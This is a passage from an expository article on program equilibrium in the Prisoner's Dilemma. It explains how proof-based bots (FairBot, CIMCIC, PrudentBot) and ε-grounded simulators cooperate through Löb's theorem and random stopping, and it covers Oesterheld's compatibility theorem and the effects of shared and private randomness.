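Barasz and colleagues proved these two results, and Oesterheld added the pairing with CIMCIC. Oesterheld's PrudentBot has a probability threshold in its second check, which makes no difference against an opponent that does not randomise. Let A be "PrudentBot cooperates with CIMCIC" and B be "CIMCIC cooperates with PrudentBot". PA+1 proves that CIMCIC defects against DefectBot, so PA proves □B → A. PA also proves □A → B from CIMCIC's program text.

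Oesterheld then takes a slightly different route, combining the two implications into one about CIMCIC alone, □B → B. The combination relies on the fact that PA can check its own proofs:

- If PA proves B, then it proves □B.
- Since PA also proves □B → A, it proves A.
- By □A → B, it follows that B is true.

PA can carry out each of these steps, so it proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B. PrudentBot's first search finds the proof of B, and PrudentBot cooperates. Since PA is sound, B is true, so CIMCIC cooperates as well.

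FairBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot therefore cooperate in all six pairings, counting each program with itself, and every pairing is an equilibrium. Mennen (2017), in *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, notes that FairBot and PrudentBot satisfy a stronger condition in the game where players submit modal agents. Even by changing their programs together, the two players could not make one better off without making the other worse off. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium, because two defectors would both gain if they both switched to cooperation.

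### Calculating outcomes without searching for proofs

Each proof above needed some ingenuity, but modal agents can also be analysed mechanically. Barasz and colleagues wrote a computer program that works out how any two reasonably simple modal agents act against each other. It does this by filling in a table, using an interpretation of □ known as Kripke semantics, rather than by searching through proofs.

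The columns of the table are stages, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each stage every sentence is either true or false, and □S is true exactly when S is true at all earlier stages. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so every sentence that begins with □ is true there, including □⊥, which is false from stage 1 onwards.

| Action | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
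| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PA-only PrudentBot against its copy | C | D | D | D |

Each program takes the action it settles on in the table. The table also shows which theories can prove this. PA proves what is true at every stage, PA+1 proves what is true from stage 1 onwards, and PA+2 proves what is true from stage 2 onwards. FairBot defects against DefectBot from stage 1 onwards, so PA+1 proves that it defects but PA does not, which agrees with the argument above.

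In the fourth row, PrudentBot's first search succeeds at every stage against CooperateBot. Its second search looks for a PA+1 proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot, which is equivalent to a PA proof of the conditional "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot". At stage 0, "PA is consistent" is false, so the conditional is true. At stage 1, PA is consistent and CooperateBot still cooperates, so the conditional is false. The second search therefore succeeds at stages 0 and 1 and fails from stage 2 onwards. This agrees with Barasz and colleagues, who note that PA+2 proves that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

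The outcome depends only on the two formulas, so any two correct implementations of the same modal agents will act the same way against each other. In 2026 A. M. Berns formalised modal agents with unlimited searches in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Duclaux and colleagues describe this library, ModalAgents, as the closest forerunner of their own Lean library for limited searches.

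### Programs that use different proof systems

So far every FairBot has searched for proofs in PA. Barasz and colleagues observe that FairBots using different theories can still cooperate, as long as the two theories have enough in common. There must be a theory S to which Löb's theorem applies, both players' theories must prove everything that S proves, and S must be able to prove that they do.

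The same argument works with □ standing for provability in S. If S proves that the second FairBot cooperates, then the first player's theory proves it too, so the first FairBot cooperates. The same holds with the players swapped. S can prove both implications, so by the two-way argument S proves that both programs cooperate. Each player's theory then proves this too, so both searches succeed.

The two theories may even contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues give an example in which one FairBot searches for proofs in PA+1 and the other in PA + □⊥, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. Both theories prove everything PA proves, so PA can serve as S, and the two FairBots cooperate.

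PA + □⊥ is consistent. If adding □⊥ to PA led to a contradiction, PA would prove ¬□⊥, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. But the theory is not sound, because its extra axiom is false.

Barasz and colleagues claim only that these two programs cooperate. The pair is an equilibrium if and only if neither program lets any opponent earn more than 3. The FairBot that uses PA+1 meets this condition, because PA+1 is sound if PA is. The one that uses PA + □⊥ does not. Suppose its opponent searches PA for a contradiction, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. PA + □⊥ proves that the search succeeds and that this opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates. But PA contains no contradiction, so the opponent defects and earns 4. The player who submitted the PA+1 FairBot would therefore gain by switching to this opponent's program, so the original pair is not an equilibrium.

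A program can exploit another without being written to do so. The PA-only PrudentBot also earns 4 against the FairBot that uses PA + □⊥. This theory includes the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and an inconsistent PA would prove everything. The theory therefore proves that the PA-only PrudentBot's searches succeed and that it cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates. But the PA-only PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds a PA proof that this FairBot defects against DefectBot. That sentence is again equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove, so the search fails and the PA-only PrudentBot defects.

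To make FairBot unexploitable, its theory must prove only true facts about what the programs output, as Levine puts it. These examples show that consistency alone is not enough. The distinction matters only when searches are unlimited. If an opponent always halts, PA can prove which action it takes by following the run to its end, and no consistent theory that includes PA can prove the opposite. Even a FairBot that used PA + □⊥ would then be safe.

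PrudentBot cooperates less reliably than FairBot with programs that use other proof systems, even when every theory involved is sound. For example, PrudentBot and a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 defect against each other. This FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when PA+1 is inconsistent, so proving that it defects against DefectBot amounts to proving that PA+1 is consistent. PrudentBot's second check requires such a proof in PA+1, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out, so PrudentBot defects. The FairBot finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates, so it defects too, and each player gets 1.

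Both programs are unexploitable and each cooperates with its own copies, so they are mismatched in the same way as two CliqueBots with different texts, except that here the players disagree about one axiom. Either player could raise their payoff to 3 by submitting a FairBot that searches in PA.

PrudentBot can avoid the mismatch by using a stronger theory for its second check. PA+2 proves that PA+1 is consistent, so a PrudentBot that uses PA+2 for this check can establish that the PA+1 FairBot defects against DefectBot, and the two programs cooperate. In general, a FairBot that searches in PA+n requires a second check in PA+(n + 1) or higher. Barasz and colleagues therefore recommend a much higher theory, which lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without becoming exploitable. The first check still requires a proof that the opponent cooperates, and the second can only add reasons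 to defect. However high n is, though, a second check in PA+n can't establish that a FairBot that also searches in PA+n defects against DefectBot.

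## Programs that simulate, paired with each other

A program can also respond to behaviour without proving anything, by running the opponent's program and copying its action. The simplest version, a plain simulator, always runs the opponent on the simulator's own text. This is an ε-grounded FairBot with ε set to 0, so it passes the test for equilibrium.

Two plain simulators, however, never return an action, because the first starts by running the second, which starts by running the first. If a and b are their probabilities of cooperating, the programs require only that a = b, which any shared value satisfies. Each FairBot's action also depends on the other's, but a finite proof can establish that both cooperate, whereas a simulation has to run to its end. If the game counts an unfinished run as defection, each player earns 1, and either could earn 3 by submitting CooperateBot instead.

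One alternative is to simulate a different match. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, considers a program that runs the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if that run returns C. This is level 1 of the ladder described earlier. Two copies of the program finish quickly and cooperate, but they are not an equilibrium. The post points out that an opponent can earn 4 by cooperating with CooperateBot and defecting in the real match.

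### Stopping with probability ε

The ε-grounded FairBot simulates the real match but stops at random, with probability ε at each run. Two copies produce a single chain of runs whose average length N satisfies N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, so N = 1/ε. The probability that a chain goes beyond n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. When ε is 0.1, the average is ten runs, counting the first, and about one chain in a hundred goes beyond 44.

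A run can stop the chain only by cooperating, so the last run returns C and every earlier run copies it. The two programs therefore cooperate with certainty, however small ε is.

The players don't have to agree on ε. Suppose one program uses ε₁ and cooperates with probability a, while the other uses ε₂ and cooperates with probability b. Then

a = ε₁ + (1 − ε₁)b and b = ε₂ + (1 − ε₂)a.

It is easier to solve these equations for the probabilities of defecting. The first becomes 1 − a = (1 − ε₁)(1 − b) and the second 1 − b = (1 − ε₂)(1 − a). Combining them gives

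1 − a = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)(1 − a).

If either ε is positive, the product (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) is less than 1, so 1 − a must be 0 and both programs cooperate with certainty. Oesterheld's full result in the 2022 note is that two versions are compatible if at least one ε is positive and neither is above 2/3.

The plain simulator is therefore compatible with every ε-grounded FairBot within the limit, but not with a copy of itself. Against a partner with ε = 0.1, it needs 20 runs on average to choose its action. A player who expects the other program to stop the simulation loses nothing by dropping the random stop, and also avoids the small loss to DefectBot. But if both players drop it, their programs never finish.

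A smaller ε loses less to DefectBot but takes longer, averaging 100 runs when ε is 0.01. In the interview, Filan called this wasteful because the programs just keep calling each other until a random event happens. Oesterheld largely agreed, and suggested that a compiler could analyse the two programs, sample the length of the chain directly and skip the intermediate calls. For two ε-grounded FairBots, it could determine that the answer is always C.

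Long chains of simulations can also lead to defection if one of the programs has a time limit. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, a plain simulator that defects if the simulation takes more than one second. Suppose one second is long enough for 20 runs of an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1. BudgetBot then times out with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and the FairBot copies some of these defections. BudgetBot cooperates with probability about 0.88, and the FairBot with probability about 0.89. The pair is not an equilibrium, because the player who submitted BudgetBot earns about 2.8 and could earn 3 by submitting CooperateBot instead.

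### Programs built from repeated-game strategies

The resemblance to tit for tat goes beyond copying. The deepest run in the chain of simulations cooperates without having observed anything, as tit for tat does in round one. Each run from there back to the first copies the action of the run below it. Only the first run's action counts, and it corresponds to the last round. The program game therefore resembles a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε and in which only the final round determines the payoffs.

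Tit for tat falls behind a constant defector by 4 in the first round only. The final round is the first one with probability ε, so the average gap in the final round is 4ε, which is also the average gap between DefectBot and the ε-grounded FairBot.

Oesterheld generalised this into a method for turning a strategy for a repeated two-player game into a program for the one-shot game. The strategy must consist of an opening action and a rule for responding to the opponent's last action. The program plays the opening action with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and applies the rule to the result. Oesterheld proved that the program inherits properties of the strategy, including how much an opponent can exploit it.

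Whether two such programs cooperate now depends on the strategies. Take a suspicious FairBot, which stops with probability δ like the original but defects when it does. Against an ordinary ε-grounded FairBot, the equations are

a = ε + (1 − ε)b and b = (1 − δ)a,

which give

a = ε / [1 − (1 − ε)(1 − δ)].

If ε and δ are both 0.1, a is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and b is about 0.47. The corresponding repeated-game strategies alternate, with tit for tat cooperating in odd rounds and its suspicious counterpart in even ones. The final round is odd with probability 0.53.

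The first player earns about 1.89 and the second about 2.11. This is not an equilibrium, because the second player could earn 3 by submitting an ordinary ε-grounded FairBot, and the first could earn 2.7 by submitting CooperateBot. Making ε and δ equally small doesn't help, because both probabilities then approach one half. The outcome depends on which program is likelier to stop the chain. If δ is 0.01 and ε stays at 0.1, the probabilities rise to about 0.92 and 0.91.

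Two programs made with this recipe are certain to cooperate with each other if and only if both open with cooperation and always answer cooperation with cooperation. How they respond to defection doesn't matter. Small departures from these conditions can make cooperation much less likely. Suppose one program opens with cooperation but answers cooperation with cooperation only 95% of the time, and the other is an ε-grounded FairBot. With ε at 0.1 for both, they cooperate with probabilities of about 0.80 and 0.82. With ε at 0.01, the probabilities fall to about 0.28 and 0.29, because a longer chain of simulations gives the first program more chances to defect, and FairBot copies each defection. A very small ε is therefore worse with an unreliable partner, though it is safer against DefectBot.

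A forgiving ε-grounded FairBot, which also cooperates with probability g after a simulated defection, behaves overall like an ordinary one with the larger value ε + (1 − ε)g. Filan suggested in the interview that this extra cooperation could go into the initial probability instead. Oesterheld replied that the difference matters more in games with several degrees of cooperation, where a program can answer each move with a slightly more cooperative one.

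### Programs with a longer memory

The recipe doesn't cover some well-known strategies. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects forever, so it needs the opponent's whole history. Win-stay, lose-switch repeats its own last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so it needs both players' last actions.

A program could try to get this information by running two simulations instead of one. But if each simulation starts two more with probability 1 − ε, the average number of simulations is multiplied by 2(1 − ε) at each level. When ε is 0.1, the simulations all finish at most one time in nine.

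Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by controlling the random numbers that the simulations receive. Each program gets an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and simulates as many earlier rounds as there are numbers before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, the program simulates two earlier rounds. For round one, it runs both players' programs on the list starting at 0.04, so they simulate no earlier rounds. For round two, it runs them on the list starting at 0.35, so they simulate only round one. It then applies its strategy to the full history. Every simulation has fewer earlier rounds to simulate than the run that started it, so the process must end.

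The programs also need to store the result of each simulation. Otherwise they repeat the same simulations, and Cooper and colleagues show that their average running time is then infinite when ε is below 1/2, even though they halt with probability 1. With stored results, two players and ε = 0.1, the programs need at most 18 different simulations on average.

### Shared random numbers

If both programs receive the same list, they simulate the same history and act in the same round. The program game is then equivalent to a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε, such programs can sustain any achievable average payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means any achievable pair of average payoffs that are both above 1.

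This can sustain cooperation where the original program fails. For example, raising the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 4 to 7 makes the ε-grounded FairBot fail the test at every ε. If a program instead plays grim trigger on a shared list, an opponent that always defects earns 7 when there are no earlier rounds, which happens with probability ε, and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1 + 6ε, which is no more than the 3 from mutual cooperation if ε is at most 1/3. Waiting until a later round to defect does no better.

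Having more equilibria also creates more ways for programs to be incompatible. One program might require its own player to cooperate 60% of the time and the other player to cooperate always, for payoffs of 3.4 and 1.8 respectively, while the other player's program requires the reverse. Each program then treats the other's behaviour as a deviation, and if both punish permanently, they soon defect in every simulated round. Filan raised the general worry that having more equilibria makes it harder to settle on one. Oesterheld's partial answer was that with shared randomness the equilibria form a continuous range, which may be easier to negotiate over than a few isolated points.

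Players also have to agree on the source of randomness, which Oesterheld called a drawback of the new design. Programs with different values of ε still halt, but they no longer match a repeated game exactly. If the players use different public lists, they are in the same situation as if they had no shared list, as Oesterheld explained in a written correction to the interview.

### Private random numbers

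Without a shared list, each program passes its own list to its simulations and so simulates its own history. The real opponent has a different list and may act differently from the simulated one. A program can therefore detect how often its opponent defects, but not whether the opponent is defecting this time.

With the temptation payoff at 7, this is enough to destroy cooperation. Suppose a player defects with a small probability q, using a random number that stays the same across all the simulated rounds. The player gains 4 from each defection, or 4q on average. The other program punishes with probability about q, almost always when the player is cooperating, so the player loses 3 each time, or about 3q on average. The net gain is about q. Cooper and colleagues prove a general condition that rules out full cooperation here between any two of their programs that use private lists.

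With the usual payoffs, each player in effect chooses between keeping 1 and giving the other 3, so payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates, not when. Against grim trigger on a private list, a player who defects with probability q gains q and loses at least 3(1 − ε)q, so defecting brings no net gain as long as ε is at most 2/3. Cooper and colleagues prove that in all games whose payoffs add up in this way, their programs can sustain any payoffs that players can achieve by acting independently and that exceed the punishment level.

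Cooper and colleagues prove their equilibrium results for one kind of program at a time, but a further argument covers many mixed pairs. Suppose two programs each cooperate when they stop without simulating, and also when every simulation they have run returned cooperation. The deepest runs cooperate because they simulate nothing. The runs that called them therefore see only cooperation and cooperate too, and so on up to the real match. The argument requires only that the simulations end. Cooper and colleagues show that the simulations end if the unfamiliar program never simulates itself, runs finitely many simulations, and passes on its random list with at most a fixed number of entries removed. An ε-grounded FairBot can meet these conditions, so it is compatible with grim trigger on a private list.

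Programs designed for shared lists are less accommodating. In many games a player could gain by randomising in secret, so when a simulated opponent reads a private random number, these programs record a special mark in the history instead of an action. In Cooper and colleagues' proof, the programs treat this mark as a deviation and punish it.

Under that rule, an ordinary ε-grounded FairBot does badly if it uses a private number to decide when to stop. Suppose it meets a shared-list grim trigger and both use ε = 0.1. The grim trigger cooperates only if it has no earlier rounds to simulate, which happens with probability 0.1. The FairBot cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and its player earns 1.11. If the FairBot used the shared list to decide when to stop, both programs would cooperate and each player would earn 3.

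Filan doubted that players would independently think of punishing private randomness, and Oesterheld accepted that the design might need to be more tolerant. It could be more tolerant in this Prisoner's Dilemma, where secret randomising gives no advantage because only frequencies count. A program could record the action its opponent takes in the simulation, whatever random numbers the opponent used.

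These results extend to three-player games whose payoffs add up in the same way, but not to every three-player game. Cooper and colleagues describe an exception in which three pirates divide gold, and two of them must punish at the same time to deter the third from defecting. If the pirates' programs rely only on simulation, share no random numbers and cannot punish by refusing to halt, they cannot keep all three pirates cooperating in equilibrium.

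## Proof-searching programs against simulating programs

Oesterheld proved in 2022 that FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot ("the simulator" in this section) cooperate with each other, even though FairBot only analyses its opponent's program and the simulator only runs it. The same holds if CIMCIC replaces FairBot, but PrudentBot has to relax one of its checks for it and the simulator to cooperate with each other.

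### FairBot and the simulator

Let A be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with the simulator" and B the sentence "the simulator cooperates with FairBot". The simulator acts partly at random, so B means that it cooperates however its random draws turn out. The proof has four steps:

1. PA proves A → B. The simulator either cooperates outright or copies what FairBot does against it, so if FairBot cooperates, the simulator cooperates in both cases.
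2. PA proves □B → A, because FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the simulator does.
3. From these two, PA proves □B → B.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

FairBot's search finds the proof of B, so FairBot cooperates. The simulator then cooperates too, by step 1. FairBot cannot be exploited, and no program earns more than 3 against the simulator if ε is at most 2/3, so the pair is also an equilibrium.

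Step 1 is stronger than the matching step for two FairBots, because the simulator cooperates if FairBot does, whether or not there is a proof of it, while a second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the first one does. If ε is less than 1, PA also proves the converse, B → A, because the simulator copies FairBot's action on some draws. A and B are then equivalent, and since FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves B, PA proves B ↔ □B. B is therefore equivalent to its own provability, which makes it the kind of sentence Henkin asked about.

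Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and provability "two sides of the same coin", because a finished simulation amounts to a proof of what the simulated program does. Unlike a simulation, however, FairBot's proof of B does not have to follow the other program's run to the end. FairBot therefore never runs the simulator, and the simulator runs FairBot at most once. When ε is 0.1, FairBot makes one proof search and the simulator runs another with probability 0.9, so the match takes 1.9 searches on average. Neither program needs an oracle, because a search for a proof that exists eventually ends.

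The four steps also hold when ε is zero, so the plain simulator is compatible with FairBot, even though it never finishes running against its own copy.

### CIMCIC and the simulator

If CIMCIC replaces FairBot, A becomes "CIMCIC cooperates with the simulator" and B becomes "the simulator cooperates with CIMCIC". CIMCIC searches for a proof of A → B, which step 1 provides, so it finds the proof and cooperates. The simulator then either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC's cooperation.

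CIMCIC only has to prove that if it cooperates, the simulator will too, which follows from the simulator's code. The argument doesn't need Löb's theorem because CIMCIC doesn't have to prove in advance that either program cooperates. Oesterheld used this pair to explain compatibility in the interview with Filan, who asked whether the proof also required the converse, that CIMCIC cooperates if the simulator does. It doesn't, because CIMCIC cooperates once it finds its proof, and the simulator copies it.

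Filan then wondered about a program that searches for a proof of the converse, and Oesterheld left open what it would do. It would cooperate with the simulator, since PA proves the implication in both directions. But it would also cooperate with DefectBot, as described earlier, because the converse is equivalent to "if this program defects, so does its opponent". The program and the simulator therefore do not form an equilibrium.

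### Why the simulator is like a copy

Oesterheld explains these results by saying that playing against the simulator "is like playing against a copy". The simulator occasionally cooperates outright and otherwise does whatever its opponent does. A program that doesn't randomise earns 3 against it by cooperating and 1 + 3ε by defecting, compared with 3 and 1 against a real copy.

Playing against the simulator is also logically similar to playing against an identical copy. For FairBot against an identical copy, A and B are the same sentence, and PA proves A ↔ □A. Against the simulator, A and B are different sentences, but PA proves them equivalent, so it again proves A ↔ □A. Against a FairBot with a different text, the equation is A ↔ □□A, with an extra □ because the other program also needs a proof. For CIMCIC, the condition A → B is a tautology against an identical copy and nearly a tautology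 against the simulator.

However, the simulator copies its opponent's action, not its text. CliqueBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against the simulator because their texts differ. The simulator then copies the defection with probability 1 − ε, so both programs earn what they would if DefectBot replaced CliqueBot.

The outright cooperation can also turn mutual defection into mutual cooperation. By Löb's theorem, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, as do CUPOD and the plain simulator. But if ε is positive, the simulator cooperates for some draws whatever CUPOD does, so the sentence "the simulator defects against CUPOD" is false and has no proof. CUPOD therefore cooperates, and so does the simulator. This pair isn't an equilibrium, since a program that defected 99% of the time would also leave CUPOD without a proof and would earn 3.99.

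### How PA reasons about random draws

Most earlier work on proof-based programs considered only opponents that don't randomise, so Oesterheld had to explain how PA can prove anything about programs that do. The solution uses the infinite string of random bits that a randomising program takes as an extra input. The simulator cooperates outright if the first n bits are all 0, which happens with probability ε = 1/2ⁿ, and otherwise runs its opponent. If ε is 1/8, for example, n is 3.

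An endless string is not a number, so PA cannot refer to it directly. But in a match with FairBot, only the first few bits affect what the simulator does. With three bits there are eight possible beginnings, so "the simulator cooperates for every string" becomes a statement about eight cases. Step 1 is then a proof by cases. If the string begins 000, the simulator cooperates. If it begins any other way, the simulator does what FairBot does, and by A, FairBot cooperates.

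The same method works for ε = 0.1 if the input is a string of random decimal digits and the simulator cooperates outright when the first digit is 0.

Other facts about the simulator are harder to prove, such as Oesterheld's example that two simulators playing each other stop with probability 1. Checking a fixed number of bits can't prove this, because the chain of simulations can be arbitrarily long, and for some strings, such as all 1s, it never ends. The compatibility results don't depend on PA proving it, because two simulators don't search for proofs when they play each other.

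### PrudentBot's objection to the simulator

PrudentBot cooperates only if it also finds a proof in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The simulator cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PA+1 has no proof that the simulator defects for every draw, and PrudentBot defects. The payoffs are the same as for DefectBot against the simulator. When ε is 0.1, PrudentBot earns 1.3 on average and the simulator earns 0.9.

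The pair is not an equilibrium, because either player could earn 3 by switching to FairBot, which cooperates with both programs. The player who submitted the simulator could also earn 3 by removing the random stop. Without the stop, the simulator always defects against DefectBot, so it passes PrudentBot's second check, and the four-step proof works as it does for FairBot.

In the interview, Oesterheld called the second check "hacky" because it tests what the opponent does against DefectBot, not whether PrudentBot's own defection would make the opponent defect. The simulator sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, but PrudentBot's defection still lowers the simulator's probability of cooperating from 1 to 0.1 and PrudentBot's own payoff from 3 to 1.3.

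Filan and Oesterheld discussed a more direct check, in which a program first searches for a proof that if it defects, its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds one. If the program followed CIMCIC's rule when this search failed, it would earn 4 against CooperateBot and would also cooperate with the simulator. The simulator cooperates for every draw only if the program cooperates, so a proof that the simulator cooperates even if the program defects would also prove that the program cooperates. But finding that proof would make the program defect, so no such proof exists in a sound theory. The first search therefore fails, and CIMCIC's rule leads to cooperation whatever the value of ε.

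The direct check works well with the simulator, but other programs can't prove that the first search fails, a drawback Oesterheld foresaw in the interview. To prove that the new program cooperates, FairBot would have to prove in PA that some sentence has no proof in PA. That would imply that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. FairBot therefore defects, and the new program, which can't be exploited, defects too.

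### PrudentBot with a threshold

Oesterheld's note keeps the check against DefectBot but makes it less strict. The modified PrudentBot has a threshold θ, and cooperates if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ.

Setting θ to 1 gives the original program in effect. With a lower threshold, the simulator can pass.

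With ε = 0.1 again and random decimal digits as the input, the simulator defects against DefectBot for nine of the ten possible first digits, because DefectBot always defects. PA can prove each of the ten cases, so it proves that the simulator defects with probability exactly 0.9. If θ is at most 0.9, PrudentBot's second check succeeds, and PA can prove that it does. PrudentBot then cooperates exactly when PA proves that the simulator cooperates with it. This is FairBot's rule, so the four-step proof applies and both programs cooperate.

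If θ is more than 0.9, PA proves that the simulator's probability of defection is below the threshold. PA+1 cannot prove the opposite unless it is inconsistent, so PrudentBot defects and the payoffs are again 1.3 and 0.9. For any ε from 0 to 2/3, the same reasoning shows that the two programs cooperate exactly when

θ ≤ 1 − ε.

Proposition 10 of the note has a small error at the boundary. The printed condition for PrudentBot to defect is θ ≥ 1 − ε, but it should be θ > 1 − ε. PrudentBot requires a probability of at least θ, and the simulator defects against DefectBot with probability exactly 1 − ε, so PrudentBot cooperates when the two are equal. The proposition's proof and the main theorem that relies on it both treat this case correctly.

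If θ is too high, the player who submitted the simulator can always gain by switching programs, since they earn only 1 − ε. PrudentBot's player can also gain by switching, unless ε is 2/3. In that case every program earns 3 against the simulator, and the simulator's player earns 1/3.

A low threshold θ has very little downside for PrudentBot. A deterministic opponent defects against DefectBot with probability 0 or 1, so every positive θ up to 1 leads to the same decision. PrudentBot still earns 4 against CooperateBot. It also remains unexploitable, because the first check still requires a proof that the opponent cooperates. At θ = 0 the second check always succeeds, so PrudentBot behaves like FairBot.

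The loss comes only from certain opponents that randomise. Suppose a program compares its opponent's text with DefectBot's, tosses a coin to choose its move if they match, and otherwise cooperates. PrudentBot earns 4 against this program if θ is 1, but only 3 if θ is 1/3. But setting θ to 1/3 lets PrudentBot cooperate with every simulator that has ε ≤ 2/3, so its player doesn't need to know which ε the other player has chosen.

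### The simulator doesn't depend on the proof system

Oesterheld notes that PA is enough to prove how often the simulator defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot needs PA+1 to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because FairBot defects only when its proof search fails. The simulator defects because it runs DefectBot and copies its move, and PA can prove the result of that run.

A PrudentBot that uses PA for both checks therefore cooperates with the simulator if θ ≤ 1 − ε, even though it defects against a copy of itself. The two programs form an equilibrium because this PrudentBot is unexploitable and the simulator passes the test.

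The simulator also cooperates with a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1. Löb's theorem holds for PA+1, so the four steps still work if □ stands for provability in PA+1. In the interview, Filan pointed out that players who use PrudentBot's kind of check have to coordinate on their proof systems, because one player's theory may be too strong for the other to reason about. A player who submits the simulator avoids this problem. PrudentBot and the PA+1 FairBot defect against each other, but a simulator with a suitable threshold reaches mutual cooperation with both.

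### Oesterheld's theorem

Theorem 1, the main result of the 2022 note, combines these pairings with the earlier ones. If 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε, then any two programs chosen from FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot with threshold θ and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium. This covers ten pairs, including each program paired with itself.

| Pair | Conditions | How cooperation arises | Source |
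|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | None | Löb's theorem | Barasz and colleagues |
| FairBot and CIMCIC | None | Löb's theorem | *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* |
| FairBot and PrudentBot | None | Löb's theorem | Barasz and colleagues |
| CIMCIC and CIMCIC | None | A tautology if the texts are identical, otherwise Löb's theorem | *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* |
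| CIMCIC and PrudentBot | None | Löb's theorem | Oesterheld, 2022 |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | None | Löb's theorem | Barasz and colleagues |
| FairBot and the simulator | ε ≤ 2/3 | Löb's theorem | Oesterheld, 2022 |
| CIMCIC and the simulator | ε ≤ 2/3 | A direct proof of CIMCIC's condition | Oesterheld, 2022 |
| PrudentBot and the simulator | ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε | Löb's theorem | Oesterheld, 2022 |
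| The simulator and the simulator | Both values of ε ≤ 2/3, at least one positive | The random stop | Oesterheld, 2018 |

The theorem uses one value of ε and one of θ, but simulators can have different values of ε, and PrudentBots can have different thresholds θ. In a larger group, every pair is compatible as long as every ε is positive and at most 2/3, and the highest θ is no more than 1 minus the highest ε. For example, if the simulators in a group use ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, no PrudentBot in it should have a threshold above 0.8.

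Oesterheld finds the result reassuring because programs can cooperate even when they differ in their whole approach, not just in their text. This is an advance on CliqueBot, which is incompatible with all four programs. But PrudentBot had to be changed with the simulator in mind, and the original 2014 version would still defect against every simulator with a positive ε.

### Other simulating programs

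The theorem is about only one kind of simulating program, but its proof for FairBot applies to many others. The only fact it uses about the simulator is step 1, that PA proves "if FairBot cooperates with this program, this program cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates with any program for which PA proves this. Whether the pair is an equilibrium depends on whether the other program also passes the test.

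The forgiving version of the simulator, which sometimes cooperates after a simulated defection, satisfies the condition because it still always answers cooperation with cooperation. PA can also prove the condition for the grim trigger program that Cooper and colleagues run on a private random list, by induction on the number of earlier rounds. If FairBot cooperates, each simulated round adds only cooperation to the history, so grim trigger cooperates in the next round too. However, the program never finishes if its list has no number below ε. This happens with probability 0, but FairBot would have to accept a proof that the program cooperates "with probability 1" instead of a proof that covers every possible list.

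The suspicious simulator, which defects when it stops at random, does not satisfy the condition. It defects for some random draws whatever FairBot does, so FairBot finds no proof that it cooperates, and defects. The suspicious simulator then defects every time, and each player earns 1. The suspicious simulator therefore earns less against FairBot than against an ordinary simulator.

FairBot also defects against a simulator that opens with cooperation but answers cooperation with cooperation only 95% of the time. If ε is 0.1 and this simulator always answers defection with defection, it earns 0.9 against FairBot, much less than it earns against an ordinary simulator. FairBot could be changed to accept a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least 0.9. But if it then cooperated with certainty, an opponent could defect 10% of the time and earn 3.1, so two such FairBots would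 no longer be an equilibrium.

A program can also satisfy the condition by simulating a different match. Duclaux and colleagues' TitForTatBot, level 1 of the ladder described earlier, runs its opponent against CooperateBot. PA can prove that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so it can also prove that TitForTatBot cooperates with FairBot. Both programs therefore cooperate, but the pair is not an equilibrium, because TitForTatBot fails the test. All the simulating programs in Duclaux and colleagues' library are deterministic, so their machine-checked results don't include the ε-grounded FairBot.

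Oesterheld's theorem also assumes that proof searches have no length limit. Oesterheld treats this as a minor simplification for FairBot, since earlier work had shown that two FairBots still cooperate if their length limits are high enough. For PrudentBot, Oesterheld warns that the details of the search matter more and raise open problems.

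## What changes when proof searches are limited

A program that has to return an action cannot search for proofs forever, so a real FairBot, CIMCIC or PrudentBot has a proof budget of k symbols and does not look for longer proofs. The budget counts symbols rather than lines because a three-line proof is not short if its first line is too long for any computer to store, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

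With a budget of ten symbols, FairBot defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof that CooperateBot cooperates is that short. Critch, Dennis and Russell suggest in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that a billion symbols, or about 200,000 pages, would be more than enough to prove such a simple fact. The outcome is harder to predict when each program's action depends on the other's search.

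### A bounded form of Löb's theorem

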